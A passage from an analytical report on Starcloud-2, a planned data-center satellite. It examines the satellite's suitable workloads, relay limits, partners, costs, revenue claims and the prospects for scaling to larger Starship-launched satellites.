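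Because Amazon manages the hardware remotely, this service depends more on the second laser terminal than the others do. With only one terminal, customers might be unable to start new jobs for a total of several hours a day.

A good test would be to take a program that runs on an Outposts server on the ground and start it, unchanged, on Starcloud-2. If Starcloud's engineers have to rewrite the program or restart it by hand, the Amazon connection will be much less useful to customers. Over a longer period, Starcloud could report the share of start and stop commands that worked the first time.

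### Storage away from Earth

Storage involves the least computing. A customer encrypts and uploads its files, and the satellite checks that they arrived intact and keeps them until the customer asks for them back. At full rate, 10 terabytes would take 53 minutes to upload or download.

Starcloud exaggerates when it describes its storage and "sovereign" cloud service on its website as "fully independent of Earth". A flood or fire at a data center would not damage the satellite, but customers would still reach their files through SpaceX's ground stations, and Starcloud would still control the satellite from the ground. SatNews has reported that Starlink outages disrupted US Navy drone tests. A similar outage could cut customers off from their backups, possibly during the emergency that made them need those backups.

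Data stored in orbit is still subject to national law. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. If the United States registers Starcloud-2, storing files on it would not help a European customer keep them out of reach of American courts.

One satellite also holds only one copy, which nobody can recover if the drives fail. The service therefore makes more sense for storing an extra copy of something small and valuable, such as encryption keys or land records, than as the main backup of a large archive. Starcloud has not named a storage customer. It could demonstrate the service with regular drills in which it restores all of a customer's files, confirms that each file's digital fingerprint matches the original and publishes how long the restoration took.

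### Which jobs fit the satellite

The table compares the planned work by evidence of customer demand and by how well it suits a single 8-kilowatt satellite with a relayed connection.

| Work | Evidence so far | 8 kW of power | A single satellite | Relayed connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzing data from sensors on board | Johnston reports that hosted payloads cover the satellite's cost; customers unnamed | Ample, unless the sensor is a powerful radar | Sees each place rarely | Only results need to travel |
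| Analyzing other satellites' images | Johnston reports committed contracts; customers unnamed | Ample | Workable | Limits the work; the other satellites need lasers too |
| Government inference | Press report; no agency named | Enough for a few models | No spare in an emergency | Good for text and small images |
| Crusoe Cloud | Signed agreement | Enough for a few GPUs | No spare if a GPU fails | Good for small inputs |
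| Amazon services | Announced; no customer named | Enough for a small server | No spare | Needs it almost all the time |
| Storage | Offered on the website; no customer named | Needs little | Only one copy | Good if restoring can wait through an outage |

Processing data from onboard sensors suits Starcloud-2 best because it uses the GPUs without overloading the link. It also seems to have paying customers, although some hosted payloads may need only electricity, not Starcloud's GPUs. Crusoe's service has the firmest public commitment, but its customers have less need for computing in orbit.

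Starcloud says the satellite will handle training as well as inference, according to Deutscher, but it could train only small models. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 6.3 trillion trillion operations. One B200 and three H100s, working at 8-bit precision and 40% of their top speed, would need about 48 years to do that.

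The four GPUs also have too little memory, 420 gigabytes in total. During training, a computer stores several extra numbers for every parameter, often bringing the total to 16 bytes each, so the 70-billion-parameter model would need about 1.1 terabytes.

Connecting several satellites would not solve the problem. GPUs that train a model together must constantly exchange updates to it. One full exchange for this model could be 140 gigabytes, which would take 45 seconds at 25 gigabits per second. Inside a server, Nvidia's connections between B200s are nearly 300 times as fast. Companies therefore train large models on campuses with thousands of closely linked GPUs. A 1-gigawatt campus has 125,000 times as much power as Starcloud-2.

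Fine-tuning a small model in orbit is realistic. Training a billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would take the same four GPUs about 24 minutes. Starcloud could, for example, adapt a ship detector to a new radar without sending the radar's recordings to the ground. According to SpaceNews, the company plans to wait until Starcloud-3 to run training jobs sent up from Earth.

### Would it be easier to send the raw data down?

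Starcloud and Nvidia both argue that satellites collect too much data to send to the ground, so computers should process it in orbit. Nvidia says this can cut response times from hours to minutes. The argument is strong when a satellite relies on ground stations, but weaker with Starcloud's lasers, because a relay fast enough to bring raw data to Starcloud-2 is also fast enough to take that data to a data center on Earth.

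FireSat is a good counterexample. Muon expects Starlink lasers to cut its average delay from 20 minutes to almost nothing. Nearly all of that improvement would come from the faster connection, which Muon could use without computing on anyone else's satellite.

The next table compares four routes for the 100-gigabyte radar recording. It uses the radio and laser speeds given earlier and assumes that a GPU takes three seconds to make the image, wherever the GPU is.

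| Route | Waiting for contact | Moving the data | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data by radio to a polar ground station | 0 to 89 minutes | 102 minutes, over two passes | 3 seconds | 1.7 to 3.2 hours |
| Raw data by laser relay to a data center on Earth | None | 32 seconds | 3 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Raw data by laser relay to Starcloud-2 | None | 32 seconds | 3 seconds | 35 seconds |
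| Radar mounted on Starcloud-2, with only the result relayed | None | Less than 1 second | 3 seconds | 3 to 4 seconds |

For a satellite that already has a laser, sending the recording to Starcloud-2 is no faster than sending it to Earth. Processing the recording in orbit saves time only when the sensor and the computer are on the same satellite. A data center on Earth also has more GPUs, and technicians can repair them.

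Saving 30 seconds makes little difference to a fire crew that needs much longer to reach the fire, but it can matter if the satellite has to react to what it detects. At an altitude of 600 kilometers, Starcloud-2 would move about 240 kilometers over the ground in 35 seconds. If a computer on board detected an unusual ship within four seconds, it could point the sensor back at it before the ship was out of view.

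Longer recordings make the saving larger. Ten minutes of radar at Johnston's rate produces 6 terabytes, which take the laser 32 minutes to send. Even if the satellite starts sending as soon as recording begins, the last data reaches the ground 22 minutes after the recording ends. A single H100 on board could keep up, because it needs three seconds to process ten seconds of data. If a radar recorded for more than about 30 minutes of every orbit, the laser could never send all the data, and the operator would have to process data on board or throw some away. Few small radar satellites can record for that long, because the radar uses so much power.

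Relay prices could also favor processing on board. If an hour of GPU time costs $3 on the ground and Starcloud charges 1,000 times as much, the top of the range Johnston has suggested for specialized work, three seconds would cost $2.50. Sending 100 gigabytes of raw data would cost more than that if SpaceX charged over 2.5 cents per gigabyte. Large cloud companies commonly charge more than 2.5 cents per gigabyte to send data out of their data centers. But a customer whose satellite sends raw data to Starcloud-2 through Starlink would probably pay for both the relay and the GPU.

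Most imaging satellites in orbit today have no laser, and nobody can add one. Processing their recordings in orbit would help them greatly, because their radios can send alerts far more easily than raw recordings. But without a laser, they can't send the recordings to Starcloud-2 through Starlink. Their operators would do better to put a small computer on the next satellite they build, or to mount the next sensor on a satellite like Starcloud-2.

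Local processing is more useful beyond Starlink's reach. In September 2026, Starcloud and the spacecraft company Firefly announced that Firefly's Elytra vehicle would carry a Starcloud computer to lunar orbit in 2028, according to Boyle's *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit* (2026). The distance from lunar orbit to the ground is about 100 times the Mini Laser's rated range, so a spacecraft there would gain much more by sending only results.

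Starcloud has partly answered the objection. Johnston told SpaceNews that 25 gigabits per second is substantial for a 200-kilowatt satellite and gives it more outside connectivity per watt than the average data center on the ground. Starcloud-2 would have 25 times as much connectivity per watt as the larger satellite. His answer works for language models, which need little data, but the radar example shows that a link can have high capacity per watt and still be too slow to keep a GPU busy.

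Starcloud says Earth-observation data is only its first market. In its laser announcement, the company said it eventually wants to run AI work sent up from the ground, because electricity for new data centers is hard to get on Earth. A fast relay would help with those jobs, since their data starts on the ground. But the case for running them in orbit depends on cheap power there, rather than on raw data being too large to send down.

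SpaceX could also compete for the jobs that do benefit from processing in orbit. It owns the relay, and AFP reported in November that SpaceX had permission to launch its own data-center satellites. By putting GPUs in its network, it could process a customer's data on the way to the ground and charge one price for relaying and processing. It aims to start deploying those satellites as soon as 2028, so Starcloud may have only a year or two to win customers first.

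A direct comparison on Starcloud-2 could settle part of the argument. The company could process recordings from an onboard sensor in orbit and also relay the same raw data to a data center on the ground. If it published the time and cost of both routes for a few hundred recordings, customers could see which jobs are worth doing in space.

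## Finding partners and paying for the satellite

In its March 2026 funding announcement, Starcloud named Crusoe as an early customer of Starcloud-2 and Amazon, Google Cloud and Nvidia as partners. It did not name the customers who, according to Johnston, are covering the cost of developing the satellite. He has identified them only as defense and Earth-observation users with equipment on board. The announcement also left out SpaceX, the satellite's launch provider and laser supplier and a future competitor of Starcloud.

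| Company | What it supplies for Starcloud-2 | What it gets | What it has said publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | GPUs | A stake in Starcloud, and data on how its chips behave in orbit | Promoted the H100's flight; no comment in the announcement of its investment |
| Amazon | Outposts server | The first flight of Outposts hardware | Its space director praised the project |
| Crusoe | Cloud software, customers and possibly chips | A module on the satellite | Announced the agreement itself |
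| Google Cloud | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Nothing found about Starcloud-2 |
| Hosted-payload customers | Their own equipment, and money | Power, a ride and a data connection | Nothing; they are unnamed |
| SpaceX | Launch and lasers | Fees for both | Publishes its standard launch prices |

### Nvidia's chips and money

In 2024 Nvidia admitted Starcloud to Inception, its program for start-ups, which offers technical help and discounts on hardware. The following year Nvidia publicized the H100's flight on its blog, along with Starcloud's idea for a 5-gigawatt data center with panels about four kilometers across. In August 2026 Nvidia was among Starcloud's new investors (Axios, 2026).

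Neither company has disclosed the size of the stake. The Next Web puts it at $25 million, a figure TechCrunch got from one unnamed person. That would be a tenth of the August round and about 1% of Starcloud. It would also buy more than 800 B200s at Johnston's quoted price of $30,000 each. Starcloud-2 may carry only one, so Nvidia is unlikely to be investing to sell chips for this satellite.

Johnston credits the data from Starcloud-1 for Nvidia's investment and says Nvidia did far more technical checking than any venture investor, according to Payload. Nvidia also needs somewhere to test its Space-1 Vera Rubin module. In August, Starcloud (2026) said its satellites should be an early flight platform for such hardware. Nvidia expects the module to do 25 times as much AI computing in space as the H100, according to GeekWire. Starcloud hopes to fly it only in late 2028, so Nvidia's interest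 lies mainly in later satellites.

Nvidia does not work exclusively with Starcloud. Sacra's *Starcloud* (2026) notes that rival companies can also buy Nvidia's space modules, and in December Nvidia unveiled a larger system it had redesigned for space with SpaceX.

### Amazon and Google

Amazon has publicly endorsed the mission. Clint Crosier called it "extraordinary innovation" on LinkedIn and said the AWS Space Team was "very proud to be supporting" it, according to CRN. Neither he nor Johnston gave any terms for the support, and Amazon does not seem to have published any.

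Amazon usually leases Outposts hardware for a fixed period, keeps ownership and collects the equipment at the end. Those terms don't quite fit Starcloud's satellites, which Johnston told McKinsey will burn up in the atmosphere after about five years, so Amazon will not get the server back. It may have sold the server, charged rent or supplied it free for the publicity. A single server is cheap for a space mission, so the choice makes little difference to Starcloud's budget, and Amazon's willingness to keep managing the server for five years matters more.

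Google Cloud's role is the least clear. Starcloud took part in its start-up accelerator in 2024 and later ran Google's Gemma model on Starcloud-1, but neither company has explained what Google will contribute to Starcloud-2.

Google is also building a competitor. In December 2025 Johnston told GeekWire that Google was paying the satellite company Planet Labs for a 2027 demonstration less powerful than Starcloud-1, and that this gave Starcloud "a massive head start". That lead now looks less secure. *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin* (Jewett, 2026) reports that Google has signed a deal to launch satellites on New Glenn, Blue Origin's large rocket. Starcloud has announced no launch contract beyond its two rideshare flights.

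### Crusoe's two agreements

Crusoe and Starcloud have made a small agreement about this satellite and a much larger one about later satellites. The small one, which Crusoe announced in October 2025, gives Crusoe a module on the satellite for its cloud service. Crusoe planned to offer the first GPUs for rent by early 2027 and does not seem to have announced a new date since the launch was delayed to January.

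Under this arrangement, Starcloud provides the satellite while Crusoe deals with customers and bills them, according to Sacra. It is less clear who buys the GPUs. Johnston told GeekWire that Crusoe could put any chips it liked in Starcloud's "box", so Starcloud would not have to pay for them. But he told Sequoia Capital that nobody would trust the company with their chips until it had proved itself a few times, and that it would probably have to act as a cloud provider at first. Both could be true of Starcloud-2 if Crusoe owns the chips in its module and Starcloud owns the rest.

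The larger agreement is for 10 gigawatts of power, half of what Starcloud's planned 88,000 satellites would supply. Crusoe would buy it for five years from 2032 at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, for a total of $13.1 billion. Johnston told GeekWire this was a contract, but he told Sequoia Capital that the 3-cent price came from one of Starcloud's letters of intent, which normally do not oblige anyone to buy. Crusoe's announcement gives no quantity or price and says only that the companies have "aligned" on powering larger data centers in space. Until either company publishes binding terms, the $13.1 billion is better read as a statement of interest.

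At 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, Starcloud-2 would earn only about $2,100 a year, even if Starcloud sold all 8 kilowatts day and night.

### Customers with equipment on board

A hosted payload can be worth far more per kilowatt, because the customer is buying a substitute for its own satellite. Anyone who flies an instrument has to test it for launch, get licenses, plan operations and handle the data. NASA notes that a hosting company can take over many of these tasks, leaving the customer to build the instrument and process its results. A small satellite can cost several million dollars, so a customer could reasonably pay Starcloud a few million for a place on board.

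Johnston told SpaceNews that Starcloud is working with "various Department of Defense entities". The company joined an accelerator run by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit in 2024. According to Sacra, its early investors include In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies. Both organizations exist to bring new technology to the government, but their support does not commit any agency to buy it.

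Starcloud also has rivals for these customers. Kepler Communications brought 40 of Nvidia's small Jetson Orin computers into service across ten satellites in March 2026. Sacra calls Kepler the most operationally advanced of Starcloud's direct competitors in the near term. That competition limits what Starcloud can charge for simple image work.

### SpaceX as supplier and competitor

Johnston told Sequoia Capital that Starcloud "definitely wouldn't exist" without SpaceX's rideshare program. SpaceX's list price, given on the program's page, is $350,000 for the first 50 kilograms to sun-synchronous orbit and $7,000 for each additional kilogram, so a 450-kilogram satellite would cost $3.15 million to launch. No rocket built for small satellites can match that rate, according to SpaceQ, a Canadian space news site. SpaceX has not disclosed the price of its lasers.

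SpaceX has launched competitors' satellites before, including internet satellites for OneWeb and Amazon, so it may well launch Starcloud's too. Johnston accepts that SpaceX will be able to compute in orbit more cheaply because it owns the rockets. He expects Starcloud to resemble Equinix, which rents out space, power and cooling for customers' own computers, while SpaceX would be more like Amazon's cloud. But Starcloud-2 will sell computing as well as room for equipment. If SpaceX starts deploying its own computing satellites in 2028, as it hopes to, Starcloud-2 could face this competition for most of its five years in orbit.

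### Two versions of the revenue claim

Johnston has said twice that Starcloud-2 will pay for itself, giving a different reason each time. In March he told SpaceNews that it would be the first Starcloud satellite to bring in more than it costs to design, build and launch, and that hosted payloads "actually cover the whole cost of the development". At the Washington event that spring, he said signed contracts for cloud and edge services (computing close to where data is collected) would pay for it.

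The two statements can both be true if the same customers are buying a place on board and time on the GPUs. But "development" could mean only the engineering, in which case other income would have to cover the launch and the parts. Customers may also pay only after the satellite has worked for months, so Starcloud could have signed enough contracts to cover its costs and still lose money if the radiator jams. Neither version includes the cost of running the satellite. According to Sacra, Starcloud had not disclosed any revenue as of May 2026.

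### What the satellite probably costs

Starcloud has not published the cost of Starcloud-2. The estimate below uses SpaceX's list price and Johnston's chip price. The other figures are assumptions.

| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | $3.2 million | 450 kg at SpaceX's list price |
| Computers | $0.4 million | Five B200s at $30,000 each, plus $250,000 for boards, storage and spares |
| Solar arrays, radiator, lasers and the rest of the satellite | $5.0 million | Assumed |
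| Engineering and testing | $5.2 million | 15 people for 14 months at $300,000 a year each |
| Total | $13.8 million | |

Starcloud had 12 employees in December 2025 and 25 by August 2026, and the staffing figure assumes that some of them were working on other projects. The allowance per person is high partly because Johnston wants engineers to spend $10,000 a month on AI tools. Insurance and operations would add to the total.

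In December 2025 Johnston told GeekWire that the company had raised about $34 million and had enough for at least the next two launches. Starcloud-1 had cost about $3 million, which left roughly $31 million for two satellites and the company's other expenses. That suggests an average of no more than about $15 million per satellite, unless he was also counting on payments from customers. Starcloud-2 could easily cost $10 million or $20 million, but $14 million seems a reasonable middle estimate.

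Later copies should be cheaper because Starcloud will not have to design them again. The same estimate falls to about $9 million without engineering costs.

### What it could earn

Suppose Starcloud-2 carries five B200s, one more than its power supply could run at full speed, and that a B200 rents for $4 an hour on Earth. If customers rented all five around the clock, they would pay about $175,000 a year, or $876,000 over five years. That is only 28% of the launch price. One B200 and three H100s, the mix that fits GeekWire's report, would bring in about a third less.

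To recover $14 million from rent alone, Starcloud would have to charge about $64 an hour for every hour of the five years, or 16 times the assumed rate on Earth. The multiple would be 11 if the satellite cost $10 million and 23 if it cost $20 million.

Johnston expects to charge 100 to 1,000 times the ground rate for specialized work, and he told Sequoia Capital that military and government contracts were near the top of that range. Revenue also depends on the number of hours sold, as the next table shows.

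| What Starcloud sells over five years | Income | Share of a $14 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 kW at Crusoe's future price of 3 cents per kWh | $10,500 | 0.1% |
| Five B200s at $4 an hour, always rented | $876,000 | 6% |
| Five B200s at 100 times that price, rented 1% of the time | $876,000 | 6% |
| Five B200s at 100 times that price, rented 10% of the time | $8.8 million | 63% |
| Five B200s at 1,000 times that price, rented 1% of the time | $8.8 million | 63% |
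| Five B200s at 1,000 times that price, rented 10% of the time | $88 million | 626% |

At $4,000 an hour, 1,000 times the ground price, Starcloud would need to rent out all five GPUs for only about 23 minutes a day to break even. But the best-paid jobs are often very short. A GPU takes about three seconds to turn a 100-gigabyte radar recording into an image, which would bring in $3.33. Starcloud would have to process about 2,300 such recordings every day for five years. That is 230 terabytes a day, or 85% of what one of the satellite's lasers could carry. A radar on board would have to record for more than six hours a day to collect that much data, and Starcloud-2 could hardly spare the power.

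Starcloud would do better to charge for results than for GPU time. At $100 per processed recording, it would need to sell about 77 a day to recover $14 million. That price is 30,000 times the ground rate for the GPU time used, but a customer looking for a ship cares about the cost of finding it.

Hosted payloads are a more likely way to cover the cost. Even if Starcloud rented out every GPU at $4 an hour, it would need about $13 million from other sources, or $2.6 million a year. Four customers paying $3.3 million each would be enough, as would ten paying $1.3 million. Those prices are believable for organizations that would otherwise have to buy and operate their own satellite.

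A kilowatt used to run a B200 brings in about $35,000 a year at ground rates. A hosted payload that needs a kilowatt would bring in about $660,000 a year if its owner pays $3.3 million over five years. Starcloud therefore has a strong reason to slow the GPUs first when power runs short, which would hurt Crusoe's customers.

Johnston's claim is therefore plausible, but it depends on a few large contracts that nobody outside the company can examine. Starcloud has not disclosed how many payloads will fly, who owns them, what the owners pay or whether it must refund them if the satellite fails.

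Even if the claim is right, one satellite would not support the company. A satellite that earns $14 million over five years brings in $2.8 million a year, while 25 employees at $300,000 each cost $7.5 million, so for now investors have to cover the difference. Johnston says Starcloud can "tread water" by launching more Starcloud-2s until Starship is ready for customers. That may take years, since Starship first reached orbit only in September 2026, on a flight that SpaceX cut short after an engine problem (Hill, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Reaches Orbit, Cuts 10-Hour Mission Short After Engine Issue*).

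### How suppliers and partners could harm the mission

If Starcloud missed its launch, a delay of a few months would cost it more in salaries than in rebooking fees. SpaceX lets a late customer apply everything it has paid to another flight, minus a fee of 5 to 10%, or about $160,000 to $315,000 for Starcloud-2. Starcloud would spend about $625,000 a month on staff while it waited. Over three months, that comes to about $1.9 million, roughly twice what the satellite would earn from ordinary GPU rent over its lifetime.

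Finding another flight could be harder than paying for it. SpaceX has told at least seven spacecraft companies that Falcon 9 is full until 2028 or 2029, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's satellite ambitions squeeze out rivals reliant on its rockets* (2026). Starcloud could use the flight booked for its second Starcloud-2, but that would delay that satellite. It could not easily switch to Rocket Lab's Electron, the small rocket that flies most often, because Electron can carry only about 200 kilograms to sun-synchronous orbit.

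Both bookings also depend on the same rocket. Falcon 9 stopped flying three times in 2024 after malfunctions, though never for much more than two weeks. A launch failure would be worse, because Starcloud would lose both its own equipment and its customers' payloads. After launch, the satellite would rely on SpaceX for nearly all its data capacity. If SpaceX raised the relay price, Starcloud's only alternative would be its much slower radio.

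Hosted payloads add a risk of delay. If one customer's instrument arrives late, Starcloud must either launch without it and lose some income, or delay the launch for the other customers too.

Crusoe could leave with little harm to itself, but Starcloud would lose the satellite's only publicly named customer. In March 2026 Crusoe announced a 900-megawatt campus in Texas for Microsoft, with more than 100,000 times the power of Starcloud-2. If Amazon stopped supporting the Outposts server, customers could have trouble starting new jobs on it. Nvidia could do less harm to this mission because Starcloud will already have the chips, though it could give SpaceX priority for later hardware.

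### Evidence that would confirm the claim

Public records may contain some evidence. The US government publishes most of its unclassified contracts, including their value, though military ones appear after a delay of about three months. A contract with Starcloud for a hosted payload would be strong evidence, but classified work and subcontracts might not appear. A private American company needs a license from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to photograph the Earth from orbit, and a radar needs permission to transmit. These filings could identify a payload and its owner without giving the price.

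A customer could also confirm its involvement by naming Starcloud-2, describing what it bought and, ideally, saying whether it paid before launch or will pay only for working service. An announcement of a "partnership" without those details would not help much.

Only accounts for the satellite itself could settle the matter, and they would have to compare the full cost of design, parts, testing and launch with the cash received, excluding investors' money and any grants for later satellites. As a private company, Starcloud does not have to publish such accounts, but its investors can ask for them. Repeat business would be the next best evidence. If a customer uses Starcloud-2 for a year and then pays full price to put another payload on the next satellite, the service is probably worth what Johnston says it is.

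## Judging what the flight says about larger satellites

Starcloud presents Starcloud-2 as a step toward the larger Starcloud-3, a three-ton satellite that would generate 200 kilowatts, and then toward the 88,000 satellites in its FCC application. Johnston told SpaceNews in March that the company had already welded a chassis for Starcloud-3. At 200 kilowatts each, 88,000 satellites would supply 17.6 gigawatts, so the advertised 20 gigawatts would require slightly more powerful ones.

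### From 8 kilowatts to 200

| | Starcloud-1 | Starcloud-2 | Starcloud-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 60 kg | 450 kg | 3,000 kg |
| Power | About 80 W | 8 kW | 200 kW |
| Power per kilogram | 1.3 W | 18 W | 67 W |
| Mass per kilowatt | 750 kg | 56 kg | 15 kg |

Starcloud-2 should produce about 13 times as much power per kilogram as Starcloud-1, and Starcloud-3 would increase that by a further factor of almost four. The second increase, though smaller, may be harder to achieve. Starcloud-1 was a demonstrator with tiny panels, so almost any serious attempt at generating power would beat it, while Starcloud-3's 15 kilograms per kilowatt would leave very little mass for each part.

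A rough mass budget for a 200-kilowatt satellite comes to at least 3.7 tons before the frame, lasers, shielding and batteries. The radiator would weigh about 1.9 tons if it weighs a tenth as much per watt as the space station's, as Johnston says Starcloud-2's does. Good flexible solar arrays deliver perhaps 100 to 150 watts per kilogram, which adds at least 1.3 tons. *Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit* (Faisal, 2026) gives a weight of about half a ton for Nvidia's new Kyber Galaxy, a fair stand-in for the computer. Starcloud therefore needs much lighter panels than these, and the actual weight of Starcloud-2's radiator and solar array would be among the most useful numbers it could publish.

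Much of what Starcloud-2 tests at 8 kilowatts does apply to the 200-kilowatt Starcloud-3, which would also rely on a deployable radiator, keep commercial chips running in a sun-synchronous orbit, and send its data through another company's lasers. If Starcloud can't make these work at 8 kilowatts, it has little chance of doing so at 200.

Size also creates problems, though. Starcloud-3 would need roughly 570 square meters of gallium arsenide panels and at least 240 square meters of radiator. Panels that large sway slowly whenever the satellite turns, which makes it harder to aim a laser. Larger panels and radiators are also more likely to be hit. If Starcloud-2's radiator had a 1% chance each year of a puncture that drained the coolant, a radiator 25 times larger and built the same way would have a 22% chance.

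A 200-kilowatt satellite also needs different wiring. At 28 volts, which is common on small satellites, 200 kilowatts requires a current of more than 7,000 amps. Starcloud will have to raise the voltage, but above a couple of hundred volts, solar arrays can arc into the thin, electrically charged gas in low orbit. An 8-kilowatt satellite can run at a lower voltage and may never have this problem.

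The schedule also limits what Starcloud can learn from the flight. Johnston hopes to start flying on Starship in mid- to late 2028. If Starcloud-2 launches in January 2027, the company would have about 18 months of data by then, but it would have to settle most of the new design earlier. The flight could reveal a bad hinge or a weak pump in time, but not whether the hardware lasts five years.

### Fifty satellites on one Starship

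Johnston told SpaceNews that one Starship could carry about 50 Starcloud-3 satellites, or 10 megawatts of computing. At three tons each, 50 satellites would weigh 150 tons, the payload SpaceX has advertised as a goal for the fully reusable rocket. Starship's flights so far have probably carried far less.

Starship first reached orbit on September 28, 2026 and deployed 26 of SpaceX's Starlink V3 satellites. One engine on the booster and one on the upper stage shut down early, according to the company's account, which David (2026) reproduces in *SpaceX Report*. On the next flight, on November 13, Starship deployed another 26 satellites, but the booster missed its planned return to the launch tower and came down in the Gulf of Mexico, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test, booster fails to return* (2026). Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower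 Catch* (2026) reports that the upper stage returned after 22.5 hours and the tower caught it for the first time.

Neither flight's cargo has a published mass. If a V3 satellite weighs about two tons, a common estimate, each flight carried about 52 tons, enough for 17 Starcloud-3 satellites totaling 3.4 megawatts. SpaceX may have loaded the test flights lightly, so the rocket's limit could be well above that. But the November flight went to an orbit only about 275 kilometers up. A rocket bound for a sun-synchronous orbit gets no push from the Earth's rotation, and climbing to 600 kilometers takes more fuel, so the same Starship would carry less. Starcloud could recover some of that capacity by releasing its satellites low and letting them climb with their own thrusters.

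The rest of the plan's arithmetic is less convincing. At 50 per launch, 88,000 satellites would take 1,760 Starship flights. If each satellite lasts five years, maintaining the full fleet would take 352 flights a year. SpaceX's Falcon 9, the world's busiest rocket, made its 126th flight of 2026 on December 4, according to *SpaceX launches 4 Earth-observing radar satellites, and 1 mystery spacecraft, to orbit* (Wall, 2026).

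The Next Web reported in August that Johnston also intends to raise production to 100 satellites a week, though Starcloud has flown only one. At that rate, with five-year lifetimes, the fleet would level off at 26,000 satellites and 5.2 gigawatts. SpaceNews described a long-term vision of launching hundreds of satellites a month to add tens of gigawatts a year. Launching 900 a month would add only 2.2 gigawatts a year, so either Starcloud has a much more powerful satellite in mind or the claim is wrong.

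### The price at which orbit competes

Starcloud says data centers in orbit can match the cost of those on the ground once launch falls below about $500 a kilogram. At that rate, a Starship flight carrying 150 tons would cost $75 million. If the same flight carried only 52 tons, the price would be about $1,440 a kilogram, so the cost argument also depends on the rocket's capacity.

The table spreads the launch price over every kilowatt-hour a satellite generates. It leaves out the cost of the satellite and its chips.

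| Launch price per kg | Starcloud-2, 5 years | Starcloud-3, 5 years | Starcloud-3, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7,000 (today's rideshare rate) | $9.00 per kWh | $2.40 | $1.20 |
| $500 | $0.64 | $0.17 | $0.09 |
| $200 | $0.26 | $0.07 | $0.03 |
| $100 | $0.13 | $0.03 | $0.02 |

Large users in the United States pay about 8 cents for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If launch costs $500 a kilogram and the satellite lasts five years, launch alone would cost Starcloud-3 twice that per kilowatt-hour. Since its electricity wouldn't be cheaper, the company's case has to count the other costs of a data center on the ground, such as the building, the grid connection and the cooling plant.

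Suppose those cost $11,000 for each kilowatt of computing and last 20 years. Five years' share of that cost is $2,750, and five years of electricity adds $3,500, for a total of about $6,250. Launching Starcloud-3 at $500 a kilogram costs $7,500 for each kilowatt. On these assumptions, orbit is more expensive even without the cost of the satellite itself.

At $200 a kilogram, launch falls to $3,000 per kilowatt, leaving about $3,250 per kilowatt for the satellite itself. Starcloud would have to build each Starcloud-3, excluding chips, for around $650,000. The $5 million assumed earlier for Starcloud-2's arrays, radiator and other hardware is nearly 200 times as much per kilowatt, which is a large gap to close even with mass production.

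Outside estimates are mostly less favorable than Starcloud's. Google's Suncatcher researchers concluded in 2025 that launch prices would have to fall to about $200 a kilogram, which they thought possible by the mid-2030s, for the cost of launching and running a data center in orbit to be roughly comparable to the energy bill of one on the ground. Google wants to compute in orbit itself, so it had no obvious reason to be pessimistic. Andrew McCalip, an engineer at the space manufacturer Varda, used a cost model to estimate that a gigawatt in orbit would cost almost three times as much as one on the ground.

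Starcloud used to be far more optimistic about costs. Its 2024 white paper, *Why we should train AI in space*, estimated that running a 40-megawatt cluster for ten years would cost $8.2 million in orbit and $167 million on the ground, excluding the chips. The orbital figure included $5 million for a single launch. By Johnston's current figures, 40 megawatts would fill four Starships, and at $500 a kilogram the launches would cost $300 million. Starcloud would have to pay for another set of launches after five years.

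Most of the disagreement is about how long a satellite lasts, how much it weighs per kilowatt and what it costs to build. Starcloud-2 can provide an actual figure for the weight and some early evidence about the lifetime. If satellites lasted ten years, $500 a kilogram would begin to look reasonable, because the alternative on the ground would cost about $12,500 per kilowatt over the same period. But the chips would be old by then, and operators can replace them only in data centers on the ground.

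Supporters have a stronger argument in speed than in cheap power. A kilowatt running a B200 brings in about $35,000 a year at ordinary rental rates. A customer who has to wait a year for a grid connection loses that income, which is more than four times the $7,500 launch cost, so paying more for power in orbit could be worthwhile if it avoids the wait. This works only if orbit is quicker. Starcloud can't offer power on that scale before 2028, and some builders on the ground already avoid the wait by installing their own gas turbines.

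The 3 cents per kilowatt-hour in Crusoe's agreement for later satellites doesn't look like the price of scarce power either. At that rate, a kilowatt supplied continuously for five years would bring in about $1,300. Even if Starcloud-3 cost nothing to build, launch prices would have to fall below $88 a kilogram for Starcloud to break even.

### The wait for Starship

Until Starship takes customers, Starcloud depends on Falcon 9, which Johnston told TechCrunch is due to end in 2028. He said it would be "challenging" if Starcloud could book no SpaceX launches in 2029, according to The Next Web. Reuters' report that Falcon 9 is full until 2028 or 2029 suggests the rocket may fly a little longer than he expects, but that would help Starcloud little if the flights are already booked.

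In March he assumed that SpaceX would be ready to deploy V3 satellites from Starship by early 2027 and would carry customers' satellites 18 to 24 months later. SpaceX deployed its first V3 satellites in September 2026, ahead of that schedule, which is fairly good news for him. If the 18-to-24-month gap holds, SpaceX would carry customers' satellites between March and September 2028.

The larger satellites may still have to wait for launches behind SpaceX's own projects. Chad Anderson, an early investor in SpaceX, said that the company's satellite internet, cell phone and orbital data center plans all depend on the current version of Starship, according to Fortune (2026). There were few alternatives among other large rockets in August, when Blue Origin was still trying to find out why a New Glenn had exploded and Rocket Lab's Neutron had not reached the launch pad. Jewett reported in November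 that Google had recently booked New Glenn, which suggests that at least one well-informed customer expects the rocket to return to flight. Another of Starcloud's rivals decided there were too few rockets and raised $275 million to build its own.

### Permission for 88,000 satellites

On March 13, 2026, the FCC accepted Starcloud's application for filing, which means only that the agency agreed to consider it, though Advanced Television's *Starcloud wants 88,000 satellites* (2026) described this as accepting the scheme. As of November 25, SpaceX's was the only orbital data center system the FCC had approved, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026).

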